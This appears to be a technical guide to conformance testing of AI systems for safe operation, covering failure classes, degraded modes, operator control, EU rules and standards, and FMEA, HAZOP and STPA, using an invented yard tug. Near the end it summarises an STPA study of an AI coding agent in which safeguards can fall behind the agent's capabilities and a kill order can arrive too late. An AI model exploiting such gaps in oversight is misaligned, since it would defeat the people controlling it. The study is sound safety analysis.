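# Conformance testing of AI systems for safe operation: failure classes, degraded modes and operator control

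## What is tested and the terms needed to follow it

Conformance testing of an AI system means checking it against requirements written before the test begins. Manufacturers and regulators have long tested lifts, boilers and railway signals this way. Most requirements for safe operation describe what should happen when something goes wrong: which failures the developers expect, what catches each one, what reduced service the system can drop to, and whether a person can still stop it. The method applies to physical machines such as driverless vehicles and to software agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file.

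In an invented example, a driverless yard tug moves trailers around a freight yard at 15 km/h. It reacts to an obstacle in 0.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s². A remote operator watching over a radio link needs 1.8 s to get a stop command through, made up of 1.5 s of human reaction and 0.3 s of link delay. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. At 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s, the tug travels 2.1 m before braking and 4.3 m while braking, 6.4 m in all. If the operator has to stop it, it travels 7.5 m before braking and 11.8 m in all. The tug can therefore avoid hitting a person who appears 8 m ahead if it brakes on its own, but not if it depends on the operator's command.

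### Object, requirement, evidence, decision

Most of the formal vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish jointly as ISO/IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", with a note that the result can also be negative. It does not define conformity itself, which usually means the fulfilment of stated requirements. "Conformance" means the same thing.

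*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an assessor examines an object, determines whether it meets specified requirements, and reaches a decision based on the evidence.

The object can be almost anything to which requirements apply, such as a product, a process, a service, a person or a set of data. With AI, the object needs to be chosen with some care. A test could cover the invented tug's image-recognition model alone, the tug as a vehicle, or the tug together with its radio link and operator, and a good result for the model alone would be little evidence of how the tug, link and operator perform together. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends starting with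 the whole system and only then turning to the AI component.

A requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in general terms or in detail. "The tug shall be safe" is a requirement, but it is too vague to test. A tester can measure whether the tug meets a more specific one, such as "From 15 km/h on dry, level asphalt, the tug shall stop within 6.5 m of travel after an adult-sized dummy enters its path." Passing a test shows only that the system met the requirement tested. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord gives no assurance about the heating element.

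Evidence comes from testing, inspection and audit. Testing in the narrow sense means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure, without giving a verdict. The 2020 ISO/IEC vocabulary puts three further steps after it. A review considers whether the evidence is suitable and adequate. A decision then concludes that fulfilment "has or has not been demonstrated". If the decision is favourable, an attestation may follow, which states it publicly. A favourable decision needs evidence that covers the whole requirement. If the invented tug stopped in time in every run, but every run took place in dry weather and the requirement also covers rain, the correct decision is that fulfilment has not been demonstrated, even though nobody has seen the tug fail.

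The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the developer, a second-party assessment by a buyer or user, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object being assessed. An assessment by a consultant whom the developer hires and controls is still first-party.

### Verification and validation

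The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarizes verification as checking that developers built the system correctly, and validation as checking that they built the right system. For the invented tug, verification means measuring whether it brakes at 2 m/s², and validation means finding out whether that is enough in a yard where lorry drivers step out from between parked trailers.

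Verification and validation need different information. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) illustrates this with a software provider and its client. The provider can have a system verified against the specification it received, but validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation that will rely on the system. A developer can therefore do much of the verification at its own premises, but will learn little there about the yard.

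Verification and validation also have other meanings. In the 2020 ISO/IEC vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean examples that they use to check progress during training, and Adelard notes that they often sample these from the training data itself. A sentence such as "the model was validated on 50,000 images" may refer to this progress check, which is no evidence that the model is fit for a particular yard. The terminology is still unsettled. NIST's draft evaluation method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), listed the definition of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI as the first item for comment.

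### Fault, failure, hazard and harm

Everyday speech runs these four words together. Safety engineers keep them apart because each marks a different place at which someone could intervene.

A fault is a defect inside the system, such as a cracked camera mount. A failure is something the system then does or omits. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification usually cited as TS 8200, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. On the invented tug, the cracked mount (fault) tilts the camera, so the tug no longer detects people close to its front wheels (failure). It keeps moving among people it cannot detect (hazard) and eventually runs over someone's foot (harm).

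The chain can stop at any step. For example, the mount may crack while the tug is parked for the winter, or a second sensor may detect the person the camera missed. The chain can also start in the middle, because a hazard may exist where nothing has failed. A three-tonne vehicle among pedestrians is hazardous even when it works correctly.

The term "fault" is hard to apply to learned components, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. The invented tug's recognition model could classify a crouching worker as a stack of pallets even though no part has broken and no programmer has written a wrong line of code. Adelard calls the notion of a fault inside an AI component contestable for this reason, and uses "error" for any AI behaviour that does not meet the design intent. This usage is sensible because a tester can observe and count errors without first finding the defects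 that produced them, which often nobody will find.

### Being safe and working as specified

ISO/IEC TS 8200 distinguishes between whether a system is safe and whether it operates as specified. It defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every other state as unsafe. A system can therefore fail while in a safe state, or be unsafe while operating exactly as specified.

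TS 8200 illustrates the first case with a bank's AI system for evaluating credit applications. A component wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this failure has not put it in an unsafe state.

The applicant would surely call the refusal an unwanted consequence, which would make the state unsafe on a literal reading of the definition. The example holds only if somebody has decided beforehand which consequences count, and for whom. "Safe" has no meaning in a test until the requirements name the outcomes to avoid, and this applies to the safe state too. Halting is usually safe for the invented tug, but hardly so if it stops across the yard's fire lane.

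TS 8200 has no worked example of the opposite case, but the tug can serve as one. Suppose its specification requires a speed of 15 km/h, a reaction within 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s², and the tug meets all three requirements. A driver steps out from between two trailers 5 m ahead and freezes. The tug reacts and brakes as specified but still hits him at nearly 9 km/h. Verification could not have revealed the problem, because every measured value conforms to the specification. The specification itself was wrong for the place, which is a matter for validation.

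Two further definitions in TS 8200 broaden what is considered unsafe. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so if the operator's screen freezes and nobody knows what the example tug is doing, its state is unsafe even if it turns out to be parked. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. A tug that loses its radio link is out of control until the link is restored, even if it keeps driving without error.

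The tester therefore records separately, for each run, whether the system performed as specified and whether it stayed in a safe state. A tester who records only performance will mark down a tug that stopped for a shadow and pass the one that hit the driver.

### Why learned components make testing harder

Conventional safety assurance assumes, usually without stating it, that there is a document from which one can work out what the system should do for any input. Adelard argues that this assumption usually fails for AI components. Developers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a person in an image, where no one can write out the correct response to every possible picture. If someone could, they could probably program the task directly without AI. Without a complete specification of the right behaviour, nobody can list every way the system might depart from it.

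Developers instead have a general instruction ("identify humans") and a large collection of examples, and the examples become the effective specification. No collection covers every combination of camera image and laser scan. The National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, and that safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that the response to an input between two training examples should fall between the responses to those examples.

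An AI system that passes its tests can still fail on inputs that were not tested. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. It could have passed any number of tests with bears in snow. Adelard argues more generally that the output of an AI model is often a badly behaved function of its inputs, with odd exceptions in unexpected places, so a pass at two points is weak evidence about the points between them. If the invented tug detects a pedestrian at 5 m and at 7 m, the tester has good reason to expect detection at 6 m, but no proof of it.

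The list of possible states may also be incomplete. ISO/IEC TS 8200 states that the outputs of a deep-learning model cannot be fully determined in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. The environment can add others, because many AI systems work in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even under the conditions the system was designed for. A novelty detector helps, but it is also a learned component, and it can miss a new object that differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in training.

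Conventional software, like a trained model, has more states than anyone can test and is often poorly specified, but engineers can do more to check it besides testing. They can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, review that code, correct a defect and retest mainly what they changed. They cannot trace a requirement this way in a trained model, and correcting a defect means new data or a changed algorithm, which can alter the response to every input, including those the model handled well before. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that testing alone can give the necessary confidence in such a component.

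NIST warns that developers cannot turn every objective into testable criteria, and that many findings about AI systems will be probabilities. For example, with enough runs a tester can support the claim that a system detects people in at least 99.9% of encounters, but no number of runs can show that it always detects them.

### The four questions

If nobody can show that the learned component will never err, the more productive inquiry is into what happens when it does. Conformance testing for safe operation comes down to four questions about the whole system:

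1. Have the developers listed the ways in which the system can fail, and grouped them into failure classes?
2. Do the safeguards detect and limit the failures in each class?
3. Does the system have degraded modes to fall back to, and do they work?
4. Can an authorised person still observe the system, direct it, take over from it and stop it? This ability is operator control.

The answer to the first question can never be a complete yes for a system with learned components, so the other three questions matter more. A stop button works the same way whether or not anyone foresaw the reason for pressing it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 similarly calls controllability important for systems whose techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

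These are the remaining terms that a reader needs, with the invented tug as illustration.

| Term | Meaning | On the invented tug |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | A named group of failures that share a trigger, a way of detecting them and a required reaction | Loss of camera view through dirt, glare or a tilted mount |
| Safeguard | A technical measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure | A bumper switch that cuts the drive on contact |
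| Monitor | A component that watches inputs, internal state or outputs and triggers a reaction when a value crosses a limit | Software that checks image brightness and sharpness |
| Operating domain | The conditions for which developers specified the system; in driving, the operational design domain | The fenced yard, in daylight, without snow |
| Degraded mode | A specified way of continuing with fewer functions, lower speed or fewer permissions | Driving at 5 km/h on laser sensors alone |
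| Fallback | The transition from normal operation to a degraded mode, a safe state or a human operator | Slowing from 15 to 5 km/h after the camera fails |
| Transfer of control | The handover of the means of control from one controller to another | The operator takes over steering and brakes |
| Fault injection | The deliberate introduction of a fault to see whether the system reacts as specified | A tester covers the lens during a run |
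| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The file that the yard's owner reads before letting the tug in |

The word "control" has two meanings here. Many standards use it for what the table lists as a safeguard, while engineers also use it for the steering of a machine. ISO/IEC TS 8200 notes that an earlier ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI uses both senses, the control of risk and the control of equipment; TS 8200 keeps to the second. Confusing the two can lead to the wrong repair. "The control failed" in a test report on the invented tug might mean that the bumper switch did not cut the drive, or that the operator pressed stop and the tug drove on. The first fault is repaired with a new switch, the second perhaps with a new radio link.

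## Choosing the requirements: laws and standards

A tester can ask these four questions about any system, but needs written requirements to judge whether the answers show conformity. Some requirements come from laws, which bind the manufacturer. Others come from voluntary standards, which bind only when a contract or regulator requires them or the manufacturer claims to meet them. Which requirements apply depends on the product, the use its manufacturer intends, and where and when it is sold or used.

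The date needs particular care now because the European Union postponed and rearranged its AI rules in July 2026. By October, it had given legal effect to only one of the standards meant to accompany them.

### Process and behaviour

A standard can require a company to have a procedure for testing brakes, or it can require the brakes to stop the vehicle within a certain distance. An auditor checks the procedure by reading records and interviewing staff, while a tester drives the vehicle and measures the stopping distance.

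Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Immaculate records don't guarantee that the invented tug will have good brakes, and a workshop that writes nothing down could still build one that stops well. Process requirements still matter to a tester because a test result applies only to the software version on the vehicle that day, and only orderly change control gives any assurance about the version the company ships a month later.

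### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* summarizes the European Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, which describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by EU product laws such as those on toys or medical devices, or its intended use can be on a list that includes hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

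Three articles of the Act deal most directly with safe operation. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and test the system before sale. The provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the intended purpose. This prevents the provider from looking at the results first and then choosing a threshold the system happens to reach. But Article 9 doesn't set the thresholds, so if a provider chooses 95% detection of pedestrians and the system reaches 96%, the assessor still has to judge whether 95% was appropriate.

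Article 14 requires the system to be designed for human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. The article does not specify how quickly the system must halt.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Its developers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they are not required to. An assessor therefore cannot conclude from Article 15 alone that a system with no degraded mode fails to conform.

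These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Its recitals give late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for the delay. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A tester therefore needs to know when the first unit of the model went on sale, as well as when the unit under test will.

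Mondaq's *EU AI Act* draws two further points about software agents from the draft guidance. When several agents coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, authorities treat them as one system, so splitting the work among them does not avoid the rules. Putting a human in the loop does not avoid them either, so an agent that ranks job applicants stays high-risk even if a manager approves every shortlist.

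Companies often build such agents on somebody else's system, so the tester may lack the information needed to list their failures. The Omnibus helps a little. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes where relevant, and give technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

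### Presumption of conformity

A requirement such as "as resilient as possible" is hard to test. The EU usually addresses this problem with a harmonised standard, which translates a legal requirement into technical terms. The European Commission requests the standard, and the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, draft it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that complies with the standard also satisfies the law, unless they can prove otherwise.

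This presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer may demonstrate conformity in another way, but it must then make the whole argument itself.

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and linked it especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274 gave the standard legal effect from 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

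On 23 July, BSI, the UK standards body, advertised the standard as providing a presumption of conformity in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). This was almost three months too early, because the presumption depends on the standard's citation in the Official Journal. Testers should check the status of every document with the body that issues it, and the legal effect of a European standard in the Official Journal.

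EN 18286 is almost entirely about process. The October 2025 draft, whose contents appear in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on quality policy, staff competence, documentation, suppliers, verification and validation, monitoring after sale, and incident reports. None of its headings is about stopping, degraded modes or taking over control. An EN 18286 certificate would show a tester of the invented tug that the manufacturer has a procedure for verifying the brakes, but not how well the brakes work.

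The presumption of conformity may not cover Article 17, which addresses the provider. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements on the system. An annex to EN 18286 maps its clauses to the legal provisions they cover, and an assessor should read it before accepting a claim of presumed conformity. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, does not fill the gap, because the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

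The standards on human oversight and robustness, which CEN and CENELEC are drafting as prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-2, would be more useful to a tester of safe operation. EN 18286 was the first to reach the Official Journal, and neither of these drafts had done so by mid-October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025, under which a small group took over six of the most delayed AI drafts to try to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the bodies skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first editions may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out, so a test report should name the edition it used.

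### Voluntary documents on failing safely and keeping control

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has a standard for fail-safe design, IEEE 7009-2024. IEEE published it on 5 July 2024 and lists it as active (IEEE, 2024). When the project began in 2017, its stated aims included procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving systems that perform poorly.

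The abstract of the published standard no longer mentions that scale. It describes a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls the standard a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. A system either meets a requirement or does not, which is useful in a conformance test but does not rank two systems that both pass. The 2017 plan is therefore not a sound basis for promising a client a fail-safety grade.

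The standard can be read for free through IEEE's programme for AI ethics standards. The working group also released the literature list it used during drafting, which has since been extended to 505 sources, including 365 systematic reviews and 70 empirical studies. Wallace warns that a source's presence on the list does not mean it influenced the text, so the list provides little evidence of how well any particular requirement works in practice.

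TS 8200, the source of several definitions used so far, is the closest match to the question about operator control. ISO lists it as published in April 2024. It covers observing a system's state, moving the system between states, transferring control and the cost of doing so, and approaches to verification and validation. ISO and IEC issued it as a technical specification, which they use for subjects not yet mature enough for a full international standard, and it is not legally binding on its own.

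A third document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), helps testers decide how far they can rely on established methods. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control equipment reacting correctly, such as a switch cutting the drive. Its standards predate modern machine learning. TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role, called a usage level, and by the technology behind it.

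| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the invented tug |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | A person detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A diagnostic model that only reports a worn brake sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers during development only, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the function they develop | A tool that proposes braking software |
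| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A route planner that may choose crowded aisles |
| D | Has no part in a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have separated the two | A model that predicts when trailers will arrive |

Of the three technology classes, Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to make up for what those standards lack. For Class III, no known set of methods is yet sufficient. A decision tree small enough for an engineer to read every branch might belong in Class I, while a deep neural network that detects people belongs in Class II or III.

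A manufacturer can lower the usage level by changing the design. If a conventional laser scanner with simple logic stops the tug, and the neural network only plans routes, the network falls from A1 to C or D, and the tester needs much less evidence about it. I expect many manufacturers to find this cheaper than justifying a neural network at level A1.

TR 5469 is a report and contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. ISO and IEC began work on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to turn its approach into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. ISO's catalogue lists the current stage of TS 22440, which is worth checking before citing it.

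### Automated driving on public roads

Road vehicles have their own rules. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted regulations on automated driving systems under its two agreements, of 1958 and 1998. The regulations bind manufacturers only when a country applies them. Under the 1958 agreement, authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement leaves each country to write the technical rules into its own law. It also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

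The UN rules address both the manufacturer's processes and the vehicle's behaviour. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, examine its safety case, have the vehicle tested and require reports once it is in service. The rules also cover what the vehicle does when it has to fall back.

### The documents side by side

The following table compares what the documents require on each of the four questions.

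| Document | Failure classes | Safeguards | Degraded modes | Operator control | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Known and foreseeable risks | Measures, tested against thresholds set beforehand | Fail-safe plans as one option | Oversight, override and stop | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028; not directly for machinery |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer's risk assessment | Detection of people, a protected zone, or both | No hazardous situation after a fault or lost link | Remote supervision and stop | Yes, from January 2027 |
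| EN 18286 | A process for handling risks | A process for verification and validation | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No, but the Official Journal has cited it |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Outside its stated purpose | Fail-safe mechanisms | Fail-safe mechanisms | Outside its stated purpose | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Unsafe and uncertain states | No specific requirement | Transitions between states | Observation and transfer of control | No |
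| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No requirements | Advice by usage level and technology class | No requirements | No requirements | No |
| UN rules on automated driving | Hazards, within the safety case | Audits, tests and reports from service | Fallback behaviour | Handover, where the system relies on a person | Yes, where a country applies them |

### Which requirements apply to the yard tug

Suppose that a manufacturer wants to sell the invented tug in the EU. The tug is a machine, so the law that matters most is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, and a tug sold before then would still fall under the directive. The UN rules and the EU's approval scheme for motor vehicles do not cover the tug, because it works in a fenced yard and has a top speed of 15 km/h, and the EU scheme covers only vehicles designed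 to exceed 25 km/h.

Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Several of them closely match the tug's situation. A fault in the control system or the loss of a wireless link must not lead to a hazardous situation. An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles itself, or both. A supervisor must be able to receive information from it and stop it remotely. Lorry drivers walk around this yard, so the fence alone does not protect them, and the tug has to detect them.

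The next step is to decide whether the tug contains a high-risk AI system. Since July 2026, the AI Act has defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The camera network that detects people fulfils a safety function. A network that only optimises routes does not, but it is still a safety component if its failure could endanger someone. In Mondaq's example from the draft guidance, software that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance is a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, an explosion or a fire.

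An AI system that is a safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires a third party to assess the product. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Whether this describes a detector that stopped learning before sale is debatable, and the manufacturer should settle the point with an independent assessment body before planning the tests. Under the draft guidance, a product remains high-risk even if the law lets the manufacturer assess it without a third party because it has applied harmonised standards.

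Even if the detector is high-risk, Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the AI Act, which would otherwise have applied from August 2028, do not apply to it, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annexes. Only the Act's classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU's consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation from 29 May 2026 predates this change, so a tester who reads only that version will miss it.

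The three articles are therefore guidance rather than obligations for a tug sold in the spring of 2027. A sensible manufacturer will follow them anyway, because the new machinery requirements have to reflect them and the tug may still be on sale in 2028. Until the EU cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation itself, compliance with those cited under the AI Act will count towards the AI requirements in Annex III. The only one cited so far is EN 18286, which leaves the manufacturer and the tester to decide how the tug should behave.

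The Omnibus also lets each member state decide whether to permit tests of such machines in real-world conditions before sale. The manufacturer has to agree on a test plan with the authority.

The tester can now write requirements for the tug, one or more for each question, and note beside each where it comes from.

| Question | Requirement for the invented tug | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Failure classes | The manufacturer shall name a detection method and a reaction for every failure class, including loss of camera view and loss of the radio link | Machinery Regulation; AI Act Article 9 as a guide |
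| Safeguards | From 15 km/h on dry, level asphalt, the tug shall stop within 6.5 m of travel after an adult-sized dummy enters its path | Machinery Regulation |
| Degraded modes | After loss of the radio link at 15 km/h, the tug shall stop within 6.5 m without a command | Machinery Regulation |
| Degraded modes | After loss of the camera view, the tug shall slow to 5 km/h or stop | AI Act Article 15 and IEEE 7009 as guides |
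| Operator control | From 15 km/h, the operator shall be able to stop the tug within 12 m of travel after a hazard appears | Machinery Regulation for the stop function; AI Act Article 14 and TS 8200 as guides |

No law or standard in the table specifies the distances. They follow from the tug's speed, brakes and delays, and the manufacturer has to show that they suit the yard. For example, the tug meets the limit for a lost link only if its electronics detect the loss within about half a second, which is also how quickly it reacts to an obstacle.

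The list applies only to this use. If the yard's owner buys a second site across the street and wants the tug to drive there by itself, the tug will enter public traffic, which national road law has to permit. The manufacturer would need to check the rules for automated vehicles before anyone relied on the earlier tests.

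## Listing the ways the system can fail

The first requirement for the invented tug is a detection method and a reaction for every failure class, so the manufacturer has to identify the classes. Structured methods are better for this than imagining accidents around a table, because analysts ask the same questions about every part of the system instead of thinking of accidents they have already heard about. A tester can also see from the worksheets what the analysts considered and what they skipped.

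The work runs in this order:

1. Fix the boundary of the system and draw it from several points of view.
2. Search each drawing for possible failures with a structured method.
3. Add failures from incident records and published lists for similar systems.
4. Merge failures that share a trigger, a way of detecting them and a required reaction, and split those that do not.
5. Add a class for everything else, with a default reaction.

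Adelard recommends analysing the system from several points of view because each exposes different problems. A diagram of the tug's parts shows the camera and the brakes, while an analysis of the operator's tasks may show that he also answers the yard's telephone. Analysts will miss that task if they draw the system's boundary around the vehicle alone.

### Going through the parts: FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine the system part by part. They write down each part's function and the ways it can fail to perform that function (the failure modes). For each failure mode, they add the likely causes, the effect on the whole system, and how someone would notice it. They then rate the failure modes and decide what to do about them, starting with the worst.

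Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. The product can rank a deadly failure below a less severe one. A failure that kills (10) but is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40, while one that rates 4 on everything scores 64. A tester should check that the analysts dealt with every severe failure, whatever its product.

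FMEA suits the tug's brakes, batteries and cables, which break in familiar ways. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the method to AI, linking each failure mode to causes, observable signals and controls. It covers mislabelled training data, tools that time out, and organisations where nobody knows whom to alert. A 2025 paper cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) applies FMEA to the process that produces the model.

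The method works poorly for the learned component. "Fails to detect a person" is a correct entry for the tug's recognition model, but it leaves out which people the model misses and in what light. Nobody can score the failure's frequency without knowing how often the difficult images will occur in this yard.

FMEA can also overlook failures that involve several parts at once. Fog weakens the camera and the laser scanner together, so an analyst who considers them one at a time will record each as the backup for the other. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues chose not to use FMEA to analyse an AI coding agent for a similar reason (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). Groups of agents pose the same problem. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a group's failure modes can differ from those of its individual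 agents because each agent acts on its own partial view.

### Asking how behaviour can deviate: HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts pick a point where something flows through the system, state the flow the designers intended, and apply a fixed set of guidewords to it. For each resulting deviation that makes sense, they record possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The method comes from the chemical industry, where the flow was usually a liquid in a pipe, but it also works for data.

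On the invented tug, the recognition model sends the driving software a list of nearby objects with their type, position and direction.

| Guideword | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The list omits a person who is there | The tug does not brake |
| More | The list includes a person who is not there | The tug stops for nothing, perhaps in front of a lorry |
| Less | Two people side by side appear as one | The tug steers around one and towards the other |
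| Other than | A crouching worker appears as a stack of pallets | The tug passes close by at full speed |
| Reverse | A person walking into the tug's path appears to be leaving it | The tug brakes too late |
| Late | The positions are 1 s old | The tug is 4.2 m further on than the list assumes |

None of these entries depends on knowing how the neural network works, which makes HAZOP more useful than FMEA for a learned component. Adelard also proposes applying guidewords to the people around the system. Too much and too little trust in the tug's display are both deviations, with different consequences.

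However, HAZOP needs a clear statement of intent, which a learned component often lacks. For example, an instruction to identify humans leaves open whether a driver sitting in his cab counts. The guidewords also don't identify the pictures that would produce each deviation, so somebody still has to find them by testing. Carlucci and colleagues add that the method does not suit adversarial situations, in which someone is trying to make the system deviate. The guidewords for AI are also unfinished, and Adelard lists a fuller set as a subject for future research.

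### Following the commands: STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

The analysis has four steps. For the invented tug they look like this:

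1. The analysts name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss is an injured person, and the hazard is a moving tug with someone inside its stopping distance.
2. They draw the control structure, meaning who commands what and what information comes back. The operator commands the tug's computer, which commands the brakes. Video and position data travel the other way.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, present when harmful, badly timed, or too long or too short. One answer is that the operator's stop command arrives too late.
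4. They look for scenarios that would lead to this. The operator may be looking elsewhere, the picture may have frozen, or the link may be slow.

The tug must stop within 12 m when the operator commands it. With a link delay of 0.3 s, it needs 11.8 m. If other traffic on the yard's wireless network raises the delay to 0.5 s, the tug needs 12.7 m and misses the requirement. An FMEA might well list "message arrives late", but its part-by-part worksheet would not show that half a second is too late. STPA relates the delay to the required stopping distance.

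Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They defined six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the agent can do. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match the agent's capabilities. If they do not, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent. In the control structure, a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself all control the company's code.

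One unsafe command they found was an order to kill the agent, issued after the harmful output. The order may be late because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning got stuck in a queue. Testing only the model would not reveal either cause.

STPA is weakest at analysing the learned component, which HAZOP also handles poorly. It can show that an error about a pedestrian would be dangerous, but not which images would cause the error. It doesn't estimate how often hazards will occur, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank theirs because they had no operational data. They also expect different analysts to find different hazards. They used a language model to propose their initial loss scenarios, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list.

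One sensible split for the tug is to use FMEA for the hardware, HAZOP for the recognition model's output, and STPA for the operator, the link and the commands. The three lists will overlap, which does no harm. Any entry that appears in only one list is one that the other two methods would have missed.

### From cause to failure, sometimes without a symptom

Engineers can rarely point to a fault inside a trained model, so Adelard borrows its terms from medicine. A cause is a gap in development or assurance, such as poor data. It produces a pathology, which is an unwanted behaviour of the AI such as hallucination or a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The pathology may cause symptoms, which are observable events in the output or on the user's screen. If nobody catches the pathology, the resulting error can make the whole system fail.

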